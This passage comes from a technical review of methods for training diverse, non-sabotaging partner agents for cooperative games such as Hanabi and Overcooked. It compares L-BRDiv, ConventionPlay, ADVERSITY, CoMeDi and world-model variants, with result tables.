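| Corner game with the scores above | 4 | 4 | L-BRDiv better than both |
| Collecting three objects | 6 | 5 in three runs, 4 in one | L-BRDiv better than both |

BRDiv and LIPO found only two of the three policies in the matrix game. When the corners were worth the same, all three methods found the full set, as expected, because agents that go to different corners score 0 and so the penalty doesn't exclude any useful convention. These games are small enough that their designers could list every convention in advance, which no one can do for Hanabi.

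L-BRDiv doesn't solve the problem of strangers, because a partner that cooperates only after a secret signal satisfies both conditions. Rahman and colleagues avoided the issue in their experiments by removing information about the other player from what each agent observes, so neither agent could recognise a stranger during a game. The adaptive agent learned about its partner only from the score at the end of each game, and remembered what it had learned over several games. They also argue that a general method shouldn't exclude sabotaging partners, because real teammates may behave that way, though they list discouraging such partners as future work.

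This position is hard to reconcile with the aim of covering every partner. Suppose a partner in Overcooked cooperates only if the other cook opens with a particular sequence of five actions. With six possible actions, there are 7,776 such sequences, and each calls for a different best response. A minimum coverage set for all partners would then need thousands of policies, nearly all of them pointless. The experiments generated between three and six partners. Some restriction on which partners count seems unavoidable. Cui and colleagues made the lack of one their main complaint in 2023, writing that existing methods failed to produce teams that were diverse, high-scoring and reasonable at the same time.

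### Reading conventions off the cross-play matrix

LIPO and L-BRDiv use cross-play scores to shape policies during training. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, use them afterwards, to find out which conventions a population already contains. They train a population by self-play, compute its cross-play matrix and sort the policies in one of two ways. The first is to cluster the rows, which groups policies that score similarly with the same partners. The second is to approximate each entry by a sum over conventions s:

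X(i, j) ≈ Σ Z(i, s) · w(s) · Z(j, s)

Z(i, s) measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly policy i follows convention s, and w(s) is the score when two policies that follow s play together. The formula predicts a high score only for policies that share a convention. In both cases the researcher has to set the number of conventions beforehand.

Grouping policies by convention can correct a lopsided training pool. Sriraman and colleagues first pick a convention, then a policy that follows it, instead of picking a training partner at random from the whole pool. Rare conventions therefore get as much practice as common ones. In a matrix game with a deliberately unbalanced pool, this raised the score by up to 40%. Sampling this way can't supply a convention that no policy in the pool follows, so a method like LIPO is still needed to find missing conventions.

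They also use the groups to build partners that know several conventions but not all of them. The final agent trains with these adaptive partners and with partners that follow a single convention. Sriraman and colleagues compared it with agents trained on a LIPO population, and with fictitious co-play, a method that trains an agent with self-play policies and saved copies from earlier in their training. The games were a matrix game, the landmark game and Task-Relay, in which two agents build an object by applying tools in one of five ways. When the conventions differ in value, the average scores, on a normalised scale, were:

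| Game | Partner | LIPO | Fictitious co-play | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | One convention | 33.9 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Landmarks | One convention | 47.2 | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Task-Relay | One convention | 18.9 | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| Matrix game | Several conventions | 33.5 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks | Several conventions | 47.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | Several conventions | 0.6 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

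With partners that follow one convention, the LIPO agents did worse in all three games than agents trained by plain self-play and saved copies. When all conventions had the same value, LIPO kept up in the matrix and landmark games but scored lower in Task-Relay, with 74.1 against 90.0. The size of λ may be one reason. If one convention is worth 10 and another 3, a team that copies the first gets 10 − 10λ and a team that finds the second gets 3, so the second scores higher only if λ is above 0.7. Rahman and colleagues found that weights that high can produce incompetent teams. Sriraman and colleagues ran the LIPO baseline themselves, so weaker tuning could also explain part of the gap.

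The results with partners that know several conventions point to a failure that LIPO's partners don't reveal. An agent trained only with partners that stick to one convention learns to wait and follow. If it is paired with another agent that does the same, the two may never start, even though both are competent and neither is sabotaging the game. Sriraman and colleagues explain the very low scores in Task-Relay this way. The ConventionPlay agent tries better conventions before settling for its partner's, which takes three to six steps in the matrix game. With one-convention partners, this put it less than a point behind the best method in five of the six settings where conventions differ in value, and 7 points behind in the sixth.

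The formula for sorting policies relies on the assumption that two policies with the same convention always play well together, which can be false in Overcooked. If the convention is that one cook loads the pot while the other serves, and nothing determines who does which, two cooks who both load will fill the pot and never deliver a soup.

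## Incompatible but well-behaved Hanabi players: ADVERSITY

A team trained with LIPO can learn to recognise unfamiliar partners and sabotage only the games it plays with them. Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this in Hanabi with ADVERSITY, which trains a new policy, the adversary, to have conventions that clash with those of a fixed policy, the repulser. Training the adversary is the partner search, and the repulser is the agent being tested.

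Cui and colleagues wanted the adversaries mainly as test partners for other agents, and set three requirements:

- **Skill.** The adversary should score close to the best known agents in self-play. Weaker partners are useful too, but researchers can easily get them by saving copies from earlier in training.
- **Real difference.** The adversary should score badly with the repulser because the two follow different conventions. A low cross-play score doesn't prove this, since a brittle agent or a saboteur also scores low. Ideally, a person could describe how the two styles differ.
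- **Reasonableness.** The adversary should not sabotage games. It should also avoid arbitrary conventions that a second run of the same training would not reproduce, because nobody else could be expected to know them.

The requirements are informal, and Cui and colleagues have no general test for whether an agent is reasonable. They rely on the training method to produce reasonable agents, then check them with measures specific to Hanabi. The method builds on off-belief learning, an earlier way to stop agents from inventing arbitrary signals.

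### Off-belief learning

A Hanabi player has to guess their own cards from the history of the game. The player's belief is the probability of each possible hand given that history, and it depends on what kind of partner they think made the earlier moves. For example, if the partner only names the colours of playable cards, a player who is told that a card is green can infer that it is also playable. If the partner moves at random, the player learns only that the card is green.

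In self-play, the agent's play and its beliefs about that play change together, which is how an accidental habit becomes a signal. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) breaks this loop by fixing the beliefs. The agent learns to act as well as possible assuming that a given policy made all past moves and that the agent itself will make all future ones. If the given policy is random, the result is a grounded policy, which relies only on what the rules reveal.

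The paper's toy game shows the effect. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob doesn't. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Bob can then end the game for 0.5 points or guess the pet, which scores 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

Self-play agents use the light as a code. In some runs "on" means dog and in others it means cat, so pairs from separate runs score 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. In off-belief learning, Bob assumes that Alice set the light at random, so he expects a guess to score 0 on average and takes the 0.5 instead. This means Alice gets 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes the barrier in every run.

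Hanabi is too large for this kind of calculation, so Hu and colleagues train a belief model, a network that predicts a player's hidden cards from the history. On each turn, the training program draws an imagined hand for the player from this model, plays the player's chosen move in the imagined game, lets the partner reply there, and uses the points from those two moves as the reward. The real game then continues with the same chosen move. If a signal gives no information about the cards under the rules, the imagined cards will match it no more often than chance, so the agent gets no reward for trusting it.

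A grounded agent ignores some reasonable inferences, such as that a partner who names a card probably wants you to do something with it. Hu and colleagues bring these back in levels. Level 1 assumes that past moves were random, level 2 assumes that level 1 made them, and so on. They prove that each level has exactly one solution for a given level below and a fixed amount of randomness in the policy, so independent runs should end up with the same agent. Their two-player results come close to this:

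| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play between seeds | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Clone Bot is a network trained to imitate human games on an online platform. Level 1 scores almost 21 without any conventions, and it already knows the colour and rank of over 60% of the cards it plays. Meta (2022), which developed the method, reported that many Hanabi players found these agents more intuitive to play with than earlier ones.

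### Training an adversary move by move

ADVERSITY changes what happens in the imagined part of each turn. It needs the repulser's policy and a belief model trained on the repulser's games. The program then does the following on every turn:

1. The adversary sees the history from the current player's side and chooses a move.
2. The program picks the imagined partner at random. With probability λ it is the repulser, and otherwise it is the adversary itself.
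3. The program draws an imagined hand for the current player. If the partner is the repulser, the hand comes from the repulser's belief model, as though the repulser had made every move so far. If the partner is the adversary, the hand comes from the belief model of the level below.
4. The program plays the chosen move in the imagined game, and the imagined partner replies.
5. The program adds up the points from the two moves. If the partner was the repulser, it reverses their sign.
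6. The real game continues with the chosen move, and the adversary plays both sides of it.

Leaving out the discount on later points, the value of a move a after a history h is

Q(h, a) = (1 − λ) · E[r + r′ + V] + λ · E[−r − r′ + V]

Here r and r′ are the points from the move and the reply, and V is the value of the position after that. The first average is over hands and replies when the partner is the adversary, and the second is over hands and replies when the partner is the repulser. V keeps its sign in both terms because it already accounts for the chance that the repulser steps in on later turns.

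Cui and colleagues train seven levels for each adversary. They set λ to 0.25 at level 1 and lower it by 0.08 per level until it reaches 0, where it stays for the last three levels. The lower levels create the unusual conventions, and the upper levels refine them. With λ at 0, training is ordinary off-belief learning, but the agent doesn't return to ordinary conventions because each level interprets the past as if the level below had played it. Cui and colleagues tested the level 7 agent, which never received a reward for a low score at its own level.

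### Why sabotage stops paying

We can see the effect of hiding the partner's identity in a simplified single turn. Suppose λ is 0.25 and a successful hint leads to one point.

| Behaviour | Points with its own kind | Points with the repulser | Training value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hint that both understand | 1 | 1 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 |
| A hint that only its own kind understands | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
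| A destructive move, whoever the partner is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A good hint for its own kind, a destructive move for the repulser | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The behaviour in the last row is worth as much as a real difference in conventions and is probably much easier to learn, but it requires the agent to know who its partner is. In ADVERSITY, the program chooses the imagined partner afresh each turn, after the adversary has chosen its move. The history doesn't help, because the adversary has played both sides of the real game, so the chance that the repulser replies next is always λ. A handshake is therefore useless, and a destructive move loses the adversary points in the 75% of cases where its partner is itself.

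Redrawing the past also matters because the repulser might react erratically to a history that its own policy would never produce, and the adversary could earn a reward just by triggering those reactions. With a hand drawn from its own belief model, the repulser is more likely to face a position consistent with its own play. The adversary then earns its reward from moves that the repulser misinterprets.

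This argument only covers what the adversary is rewarded for in training. In a real game with the repulser, the adversary could still work out from odd replies that its partner is a stranger, but training has given it no incentive to use that knowledge harmfully. Lauffer and colleagues later found that a related method of hiding the partner's identity did not prevent sabotage in their games.

### Twelve adversaries and a baseline

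Cui and colleagues used four repulsers. Rank Bot was trained with other-play, which in Hanabi tends to produce agents that use rank hints to mark playable cards. Color Bot received extra reward in training for hinting colours. The others were Clone Bot and a level 5 agent from off-belief learning, called OBL below. Cui and colleagues trained three adversaries for each repulser, with different random seeds.

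As a baseline, they trained agents called self-play worst responses. These agents play whole games, 75% with themselves and 25% with the repulser, and the reward is reversed in games with the repulser. The baseline is a simpler version of LIPO with one fixed opponent instead of a population. The table shows averages over three seeds.

| Repulser | Worst response: self-play | With repulser | Between seeds | ADVERSITY: self-play | With repulser | Between seeds |
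|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 23.86 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 24.22 | 1.94 | 24.09 |
| Color Bot | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.36 | 24.03 | 2.98 | 10.93 |
| Clone Bot | 23.90 | 0.00 | 6.22 | 23.94 | 7.48 | 21.38 |
| OBL | 23.82 | 0.00 | 3.39 | 24.11 | 9.07 | 8.33 |

Both methods produce skilled agents, but the baseline lowers the repulser's score more, so selecting on this score alone would favor the baseline. However, two worst responses to the same repulser can hardly play together, so each run must have produced a different strategy. The adversaries to Rank Bot, by contrast, cooperate with each other almost as well as with themselves.

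Even occasional misunderstandings can produce average scores close to zero, because losing the third life wipes out the whole score.

The researchers also recorded how often each agent makes a given move right after a given move by its partner. Rank Bot's adversaries consistently use colour hints to mark playable cards, so a human could describe how they differ from Rank Bot. OBL tends to answer a discard with another discard, but its adversaries learned to discard their last card as a signal to play.

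### Counting sabotage

Cui and colleagues count a sabotage whenever an agent plays a card that it must know is unplayable from the information revealed so far. For example, if a player knows that a card is a 5 and no stack has reached 4, playing it can only cost a life. They counted sabotages by each trained agent over 1,000 games per pair:

| Partner | Worst response | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 2.36 | 0.06 |
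| Color Bot | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| OBL | 2.04 | 0.09 |
| The repulsers it didn't train with | 1.57 | 0.05 |

The first four rows pair each agent with its own repulser. An ordinary OBL agent playing with itself makes about 0.057 such plays per game, through mistakes or risky bets, so the adversaries' rate is close to normal. The last row is strong evidence of a handshake, because the worst responses sabotage games with agents they never met in training and so must be reacting to any partner that isn't one of their own.

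The count misses some sabotage. Color Bot mostly gives colour hints, and a player who knows only that a card is red usually can't be sure that it is unplayable. The worst response to Color Bot instead plays cards it has had no hint about. This is terrible play, but the strict definition doesn't count it, so the figure for Color Bot is only 1.14. The definition also leaves out destructive discards, such as knowingly throwing away the only 5 of a colour.

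Blind plays do show up in the number of lives lost. The worst responses caused 2.67 of the three life losses per game, while ADVERSITY agents caused 1.42, or about half, as we would expect from two players who misread each other. Counting lives can't distinguish a hint that means something else from a hint meant to mislead. For that distinction, the evidence comes from the training method, which gives the adversary no way to choose its hints according to its partner.

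### Scores that fall gradually

The pattern of scores across partners is another sign of sabotage. A reasonable player should do worse as its partner's conventions become less like its own but still get some points with most partners, whereas a saboteur scores close to zero with everyone else.

The adversaries to Rank Bot fit the first pattern. They scored about 20 with Color Bot and with OBL, about 10 with Clone Bot, and about 2 with Rank Bot. In the full matrix for the baseline, no worst response scored above 3.3 with any of the four repulsers. But a smaller matrix in the same paper includes two worst responses that scored about 10 with Rank Bot, so the baseline's results aren't quite as uniform as they appear in the full matrix.

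Individual results give a less tidy picture of ADVERSITY than the averages do:

| Repulser | Its score with each adversary | Scores of the three pairs of adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 2.18, 1.56, 2.07 | 24.04, 24.22, 23.99 |
| Color Bot | 3.53, 4.28, 1.12 | 8.67, 21.15, 2.97 |
| Clone Bot | 4.88, 10.62, 6.94 | 20.28, 22.24, 21.61 |
| OBL | 1.67, 20.00, 5.53 | 2.17, 8.86, 13.96 |

One of the adversaries to OBL scored 20.00 with it, so it is barely an adversary. Another scored below 2.3 with all four repulsers, and its best score with any agent other than itself was 8.86. Cui and colleagues treat the same pattern as a warning sign in the baseline. But the adversaries to OBL average only 0.09 sabotages per game, so the second one probably isn't sabotaging. More likely, it follows conventions that no other agent shares. Low scores with every other agent are therefore grounds for suspicion,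 but they don't prove sabotage.

This agent also shows how the three requirements can conflict. Cui and colleagues object to arbitrary conventions because another run wouldn't reproduce them, and the adversaries to OBL do poorly by that standard. Those to Color Bot are mixed, since two of the three play well together and the third plays badly with both. The researchers note these exceptions but don't explain them. One plausible reason is that a player who relies on rank hints has an obvious opposite, while there are many ways to differ from OBL and none stands out. Noise may also contribute. Hu and colleagues found that independent runs drift apart at higher levels even in their toy game, because some positions come up rarely and errors grow from level to level. The last three levels also don't push an adversary away from the repulser, which might let it drift back.

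The belief models are a further source of error. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) points out that off-belief learning uses its belief model on games unlike those it was trained on. This problem is probably worse in ADVERSITY, where the repulser's belief model has to interpret moves by an agent trained to play differently. The program draws ten hands, keeps the first one that is possible given the cards already seen, and skips the turn if none is, which happens less than 1% of the time. This rules out impossible hands but not unlikely ones. *Off-Team Learning* also warns that any neural network may become unreliable with a new partner. Some of the repulsers' low scores may therefore come from unfamiliar histories rather than a conflict of conventions, and the ADVERSITY experiments don't separate these two causes.

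### What the search added

The four repulsers already differed a lot. Rank Bot and Color Bot scored under 5 together without any adversarial training. With Rank Bot as the repulser, ADVERSITY mostly rediscovered a known style, since the new agents play well with Color Bot.

The search was more useful for OBL. OBL scored 12.21, 22.52 and 15.90 with the other three repulsers, so its lowest score in a test with those partners would have been about 12. With two of the adversaries, it scored only 5.53 and 1.67. Measured against the adversaries' own self-play scores, OBL's regret is at least 18.5 points with one and 22.5 with the other. The same calculation gives only 4.1 for the failed adversary.

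Producing these partners took a lot of computation. For each policy, the researchers ran 6,400 games in parallel over three million gradient steps. Each adversary needed seven policies plus their belief models, so twelve adversaries took 84 policies. The researchers didn't have enough computing power to train all seven levels at once, so they trained the first four before the other three. Cui and colleagues call the amount of computation their main limitation. In principle, one could keep training new policies to be adversarial to earlier ones until the pool covered many styles, but they didn't try this.

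### Test partners in later Hanabi work

Cui and colleagues published their agents as test partners for others. Later Hanabi studies have often chosen partners in other ways. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, by Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), describes cross-play between seeds of one algorithm as an easy stand-in for playing with different agents, and tests its agent with partners from other algorithms. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) uses a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, and pairs ten agents trained by its own method and ten trained by a standard one. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023), which studies how agents adapt to new partners, reports results for pools of low, medium and high diversity. These results vary so much with the partners that the paper recommends that researchers describe their pools in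 full.

The most direct alternative is to test with imitations of people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, cite ADVERSITY as one way to get varied partners, but argue that human strategies matter in their own right. They trained networks on 101,096 two-player games from an online Hanabi site, then improved them by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from human play. Two of these networks averaged 22.76 when playing together. A level 4 agent trained by off-belief learning scored 21.04 with them, the best two-player result among the tested methods, while an agent trained by other-play scored 13.91.

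The level 4 agent therefore lost less than 2 points compared with the stand-ins' own play, while a closely related agent lost over 22 with its worst adversary. Both results can be right because ADVERSITY shows that the agent fails with at least one skilled player, and the human stand-ins show that it does well with one large community. However, every game in the training data followed the same family of conventions, written by players on that site. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this family still includes varied styles, but a pool drawn from it can't show how an agent would do with people who learned to play elsewhere.

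Some newer agents may clash less to begin with. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), mixed teams of two language models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, scored between what each model scored with copies of itself, unlike mixed teams of most agents trained by reinforcement learning. The study calls this evidence preliminary, and it covers just one pair of models, neither trained to clash with the other.

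### Why the method fits Hanabi

ADVERSITY and off-belief learning both require a game in which players take turns and everyone sees each move. In the one-move corridor game, two robots swerve at the same moment, so there are no earlier moves to reinterpret. Off-belief learning is then identical to self-play and settles on left or right by chance. Hu and colleagues suggest working around this by putting simultaneous moves in order and hiding the first until the second has been made, but the order the researcher chooses can change the resulting policy.

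The method also depends on hidden information. A Hanabi player's history fits many possible hands, so the program can replace the real hand with one that suits the repulser. In the standard Overcooked kitchens, both cooks see everything, so the history fits only one state of the kitchen and redrawing it changes nothing.

Sarkar and colleagues, who work on Overcooked, raise a related objection. They call ADVERSITY a strong choice for games where players mainly have to infer hidden information from each other's moves, and expect it to outperform their own method, CoMeDi, in Hanabi. In their games, however, two mismatched partners can reach states that neither would reach in self-play. Reinterpreting past moves cannot make such a state look like self-play, so an agent can still tell from the state that its partner is unfamiliar.

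## Handshakes and mixed-play in Overcooked: CoMeDi

CoMeDi (Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity) trains teams to keep cooperating in states that reveal a partner is unfamiliar. Sarkar and colleagues developed it for games such as Overcooked, where both players see everything and the main problem is dividing the work. The method trains a series of two-player teams with different conventions, and researchers then use those teams to train a single agent that plays with people.

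### When a new convention adds value

Suppose D is a set of conventions that an agent could follow. For each partner it might meet, we take the convention in D that scores highest with that partner, then average these scores over all partners:

S(D) = E[ max J(π\*, π) ]

Here π is drawn from the partners that might turn up, and the maximum is over all π\* in D, the set of conventions. Sarkar and colleagues call this a nearest-neighbour score because it matches each partner with the most compatible convention in D.

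Now add a new convention πₙ. No partner's best score can fall, because the old conventions are still available. For a partner that follows πₙ itself, the best score was the one with the most compatible old convention, and it is now at least the self-play score of πₙ. If such a partner turns up with probability p(πₙ), then

S(Dₙ) ≥ S(Dₙ₋₁) + p(πₙ) · [J(πₙ, πₙ) − max J(πₙ, π\*)]

If half of all partners in the robot corridor example swerve left and half swerve right, a set containing only "swerve left" scores 0.5. Adding "swerve right" raises the score by at least 0.5 × (1 − 0), to 1. The term in parentheses is 1 − 1 for a second copy of "swerve left" and 0 − 0 for "drive straight", so the lower bound on the gain is 0 for both.

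The bracket is LIPO's objective with a penalty weight of 1, but CoMeDi trains its teams one after another. The first team learns by ordinary self-play, and each later team is penalized for its compatibility with the most compatible earlier team. The program re-estimates which team that is throughout training. Sarkar and colleagues found this more stable than training all teams at once, because the earlier teams no longer change.

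### A plate in the wrong place

Nobody knows p(πₙ), so the training objective leaves it out. As a result, the bracketed term can be large for a policy that no real partner would follow.

In an example from Sarkar and colleagues, a blue cook starts each game by putting a plate down in a strange place. If the green cook belongs to the same team, it picks the plate up, and the two make soup as usual. A cook from another team ignores the plate and keeps collecting onions. When blue sees that the plate hasn't moved, it sabotages the game, for instance by doing nothing until the end. The misplaced plate is a handshake that takes only a few moves, and both teams might otherwise divide the cooking in exactly the same way.

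Handshakes are easy to learn in self-play because the team never reaches a state where the plate lies untouched. Blue's actions in that state therefore don't affect its self-play score. Only the cross-play penalty shapes them, and it rewards blue for sabotaging the game.

Redrawing hidden cards, as ADVERSITY does in Hanabi, is no help here because the plate is in plain view.

### Mixed-play

CoMeDi instead makes the untouched plate an ordinary sight, by training the team to play on from such states. Alongside its self-play and cross-play games, the program plays a third type of game, called mixed-play:

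1. It picks a random time step at which a switch will happen.
2. Until the switch, it decides at random, at every step and for each cook separately, whether the new policy or the most compatible earlier one chooses the move. It discards these moves and any points they earn.
3. At the switch, the new policy takes over both cooks and plays to the end of the game. Nothing tells the policy that this has happened.
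4. The program trains on the second part only, as though the state at the switch were the start of a self-play game. Points always count in the policy's favour.

Each new team therefore maximises

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α · J(πₙ, π\*) + β · J_M(πₙ, π\*)

where J_M is the score from the second part of the mixed-play games, and α and β are the weights on cross-play and mixed-play.

With mixed-play, blue can no longer infer from an untouched plate that low scores will be rewarded, because its partner may be a copy of itself. Suppose blue could still earn R points from that state by cooperating. Cooperation would lower its reward by αR in a cross-play game and raise it by βR in a mixed-play game. If the state came up equally often in both, cooperating would increase blue's expected reward whenever β is larger than α. The real frequencies differ, but Sarkar and colleagues used weights of this kind in Overcooked,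 with α = 0.5 and β = 1.

Mixed-play relies on handshakes lowering the score. After the switch, two copies of the new policy could repeat the handshake, recognise each other and start cooperating, but doing this with plates wastes time. If the players had a signal that took no time, such as a light that either could flash at any moment, they could repeat it at every step and sabotage only the partners who don't respond. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest removing such signals from the game or penalising their use.

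### Blind Bandits and Balance Beam

The first test game, Blind Bandits, needs no mixed-play because neither player sees the other's moves, so a handshake is impossible. Each player makes k moves, left or right. The team scores S if the first player opens with left and the second player finishes with left, regardless of the other moves. It scores G if the first player opens with right, the second player finishes with right and all other moves are left. Everything else scores 0.

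With three moves each, random play earns S in one game out of four and G in one out of 64. Early in training, opening with left is therefore worth S/2 on average and opening with right only G/32, so self-play drifts towards S unless G is more than 16 times as large. Sarkar and colleagues compared CoMeDi with ADAP, a method that rewards policies for acting differently in the same states. In ten runs with ADAP, almost every policy ended up at S, because policies can reach it in many ways that look different. Under CoMeDi's cross-play penalty, once one team has settled on S, any other team that does so gets S − S = 0, while a team that reaches G keeps the full G. With α at 1, the second team consistently converged to G.

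Balance Beam allows handshakes. Two players stand on a line with five positions. On each of two turns, both must move one or two places at the same time. They earn a point if they land on the same place and lose a little if they don't, so a perfect score is 2. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, which makes sabotage easy.

Sarkar and colleagues wrote two test partners by hand, one that prefers to move left when moves are equally good and one that prefers right. The first trained team scored 2 with itself, 1.368 with the right-biased partner and 0.384 with the left-biased one, so a useful second team would play well with the left-biased partner. The table shows the results for different mixed-play weights. The last column gives the two teams' combined nearest-neighbour score, calculated from their scores with the test partners, assuming both partners are equally likely.

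| Mixed-play weight β | Self-play | With the first team | Cross-play games with a step off the line | With the left-biased partner | Score of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team only | 2.000 | – | – | 0.384 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 | 1.30 |

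Even a small amount of mixed-play stopped the steps off the line. At a weight of 1, the second team made the same moves as the first in 24% of their games together, so too much mixed-play suppresses the differences the method is meant to find. The cross-play penalty alone improved the set from 0.88 to 1.25, and mixed-play at its best setting added another 0.13. Two ADAP teams reached 1.08 by the same calculation.

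### One agent from eight teams

For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues used CoMeDi to train eight teams per kitchen, then trained a single "convention-aware" agent. The agent learns partly by self-play and partly by imitating recordings of each team's games with itself. It has no memory, so it chooses its moves only from the current state of the kitchen. An agent can also use the population by learning a best response to the eight teams, and Sriraman and colleagues later tested this kind of CoMeDi agent separately from the imitation-based one.

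In the user study, the CoMeDi agent had three rivals. One was trained in the same way on eight teams made without mixed-play, another on eight ADAP teams, and the third was a plain self-play agent. The participants were 25 people recruited online, with varying experience of the game and about $10 each for 40 minutes. In each of two kitchens, Cramped Room and then Coordination Ring, they played two games alone and two 40-second games with each agent, in random order. They also rated every agent on eight statements, such as whether it blocked their progress. The average scores, in soups per game, were:

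| Agent | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| Without mixed-play | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| ADAP | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |

CoMeDi's lead over each of the other agents was statistically significant in both kitchens (p < 0.001), and in Coordination Ring participants also rated it best on every statement. Participants complained that the self-play and ADAP agents stood in their way or stopped working. The CoMeDi agent had weaknesses too. One participant noticed that it would break a rhythm the two of them had established, which Sarkar and colleagues attributed to its lack of memory. In Cramped Room, some CoMeDi agents picked up an onion and then stood still if the human didn't fetch a plate. That situation had never come up in self-play, so the agents had no example to imitate.

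Sarkar and colleagues' abstract describes CoMeDi as "surpassing human-level performance". This rests on results from two small kitchens, where CoMeDi was compared with one expert human player who had practised adapting to different styles. Eight people played with the expert in person, without talking, after playing with all the agents. In Coordination Ring they averaged 3.25 soups, against 3.68 for a larger, separate group who played with CoMeDi online, a difference that is only just significant (p = 0.045). In Cramped Room, CoMeDi beat the expert by a clearer margin, but so did the agent trained without mixed-play. The eight had more practice than the online group, which if anything should have favoured the expert. But a comparison with a single expert is weak evidence for a claim about human-level performance.

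Sarkar and colleagues also checked which of the eight conventions people followed. They trained a classifier to identify the convention a kitchen state belonged to and applied it to 5,000 states from the games with people. It assigned about half of them to one convention with more than 50% confidence. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 participants mostly followed the convention of the first team, which was trained by plain self-play. Three mostly followed the eighth and two the third, while three of the eight conventions hardly appeared. In Cramped Room, 16 people mostly followed the fifth convention and eight mostly followed the second. So the later teams were useful, especially in Cramped Room, but the cross-play penalty also produced conventions that these participants rarely used, because the objective leaves out p(πₙ).

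### How much mixed-play contributed

In Coordination Ring, participants scored 1.6 more soups with CoMeDi than with the self-play agent, and removing mixed-play reduced this gain by 1.2 soups. In Cramped Room, the gain was 1.04 soups, and removing mixed-play reduced it by 0.44.

The appendix reports further tests in all five standard kitchens with two held-out partners from Carroll and colleagues, one trained in a population of agents and one trained with an imitation of human players. Averaged over the kitchens, the CoMeDi agent served 2.96 soups with the first and 2.95 with the second. The agent trained with the cross-play penalty but without mixed-play served 1.93 and 2.28, slightly fewer than the self-play agent's 2.02 and 2.56, so the penalty alone did not help here, although it had in Balance Beam.

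CoMeDi's results varied by kitchen. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent outscored CoMeDi 4.52 to 2.94 with the partner trained on imitated human play, and in Forced Coordination CoMeDi scored only 0.37 with the other partner. Sarkar and colleagues suspect that the agents that did best in these cases had learned the partner's convention by chance.

These gains don't show that mixed-play helped by removing sabotage. The final agent imitated games that each team played with itself, and a team that sabotages only strangers would not do it there. The agent could still copy handshakes and generally weak play from those games. In Coordination Ring, the teams trained without mixed-play served between 2.75 and 4.56 soups with themselves, while the CoMeDi teams served between 4.92 and 5.99. Mixed-play also starts a team from many states it would otherwise never see, and this extra practice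 may have improved its play. The study has no count of sabotage in Overcooked that would separate these explanations.

### Simulating the switch

CoMeDi needs a lot of games. At each training step, the program has to play cross-play games with every earlier team to find the most compatible one, and then mixed-play games as well. *Efficient Generation Of Diverse Cooperative Agents With World Models* replaces the mixed-play games with simulated ones. The basic version, XPM-Sim, assumes that the program can calculate exactly how the game responds to any pair of moves. It works as follows:

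1. The program plays real self-play and cross-play games and stores the states they pass through.
2. From stored states of both types, it simulates the new policy playing with itself, and these points count in the policy's favour.
3. From stored cross-play states, it simulates the new policy playing with the most compatible earlier one, and these points count against it.

Step 2 serves the same purpose as mixed-play because the policy must cooperate with its own copy in states that only play with a stranger would reach. A mixed-play game provides one such starting state, at the moment of the switch. XPM-Sim can start from any state in a stored game, which the researchers expected to leave fewer states where a policy benefits from sabotage.

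The full method, XPM-WM, is for games with unknown dynamics. It learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and both players' moves. It trains this model alongside the first self-play agent and refines it as it adds more agents. Training the first agent and the model takes 20 to 80 million game steps in Overcooked, but each later agent needs only 2 to 6 million. The number of real games per training step also stays constant as the population grows, whereas with LIPO and CoMeDi it rises with every new team.

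### Counting the players who leave

Sabotage is hard to define in Overcooked, so the researchers measured it directly in the landmark game, adding a boundary that ends the game as soon as a player crosses it. They trained eight agents with each method, paired each agent with the ones before it and counted the games that ended early.

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play games that ended early |
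|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 2.12 | 59% |
| CoMeDi | 30.67 | 9% |
| XPM-Sim | 21.50 | 1.1% |

The averages include the first agent, which has no predecessor and counts as zero. All of CoMeDi's early exits came from the last two agents, in 17.5% and 57% of their games. This is probably because the game has only four landmarks. Once earlier agents have taken them all, a new agent has few ways left to be incompatible without sabotage, and the penalty pushes it towards sabotage. XPM-Sim's exits all came from the seventh agent, in 9% of its games.

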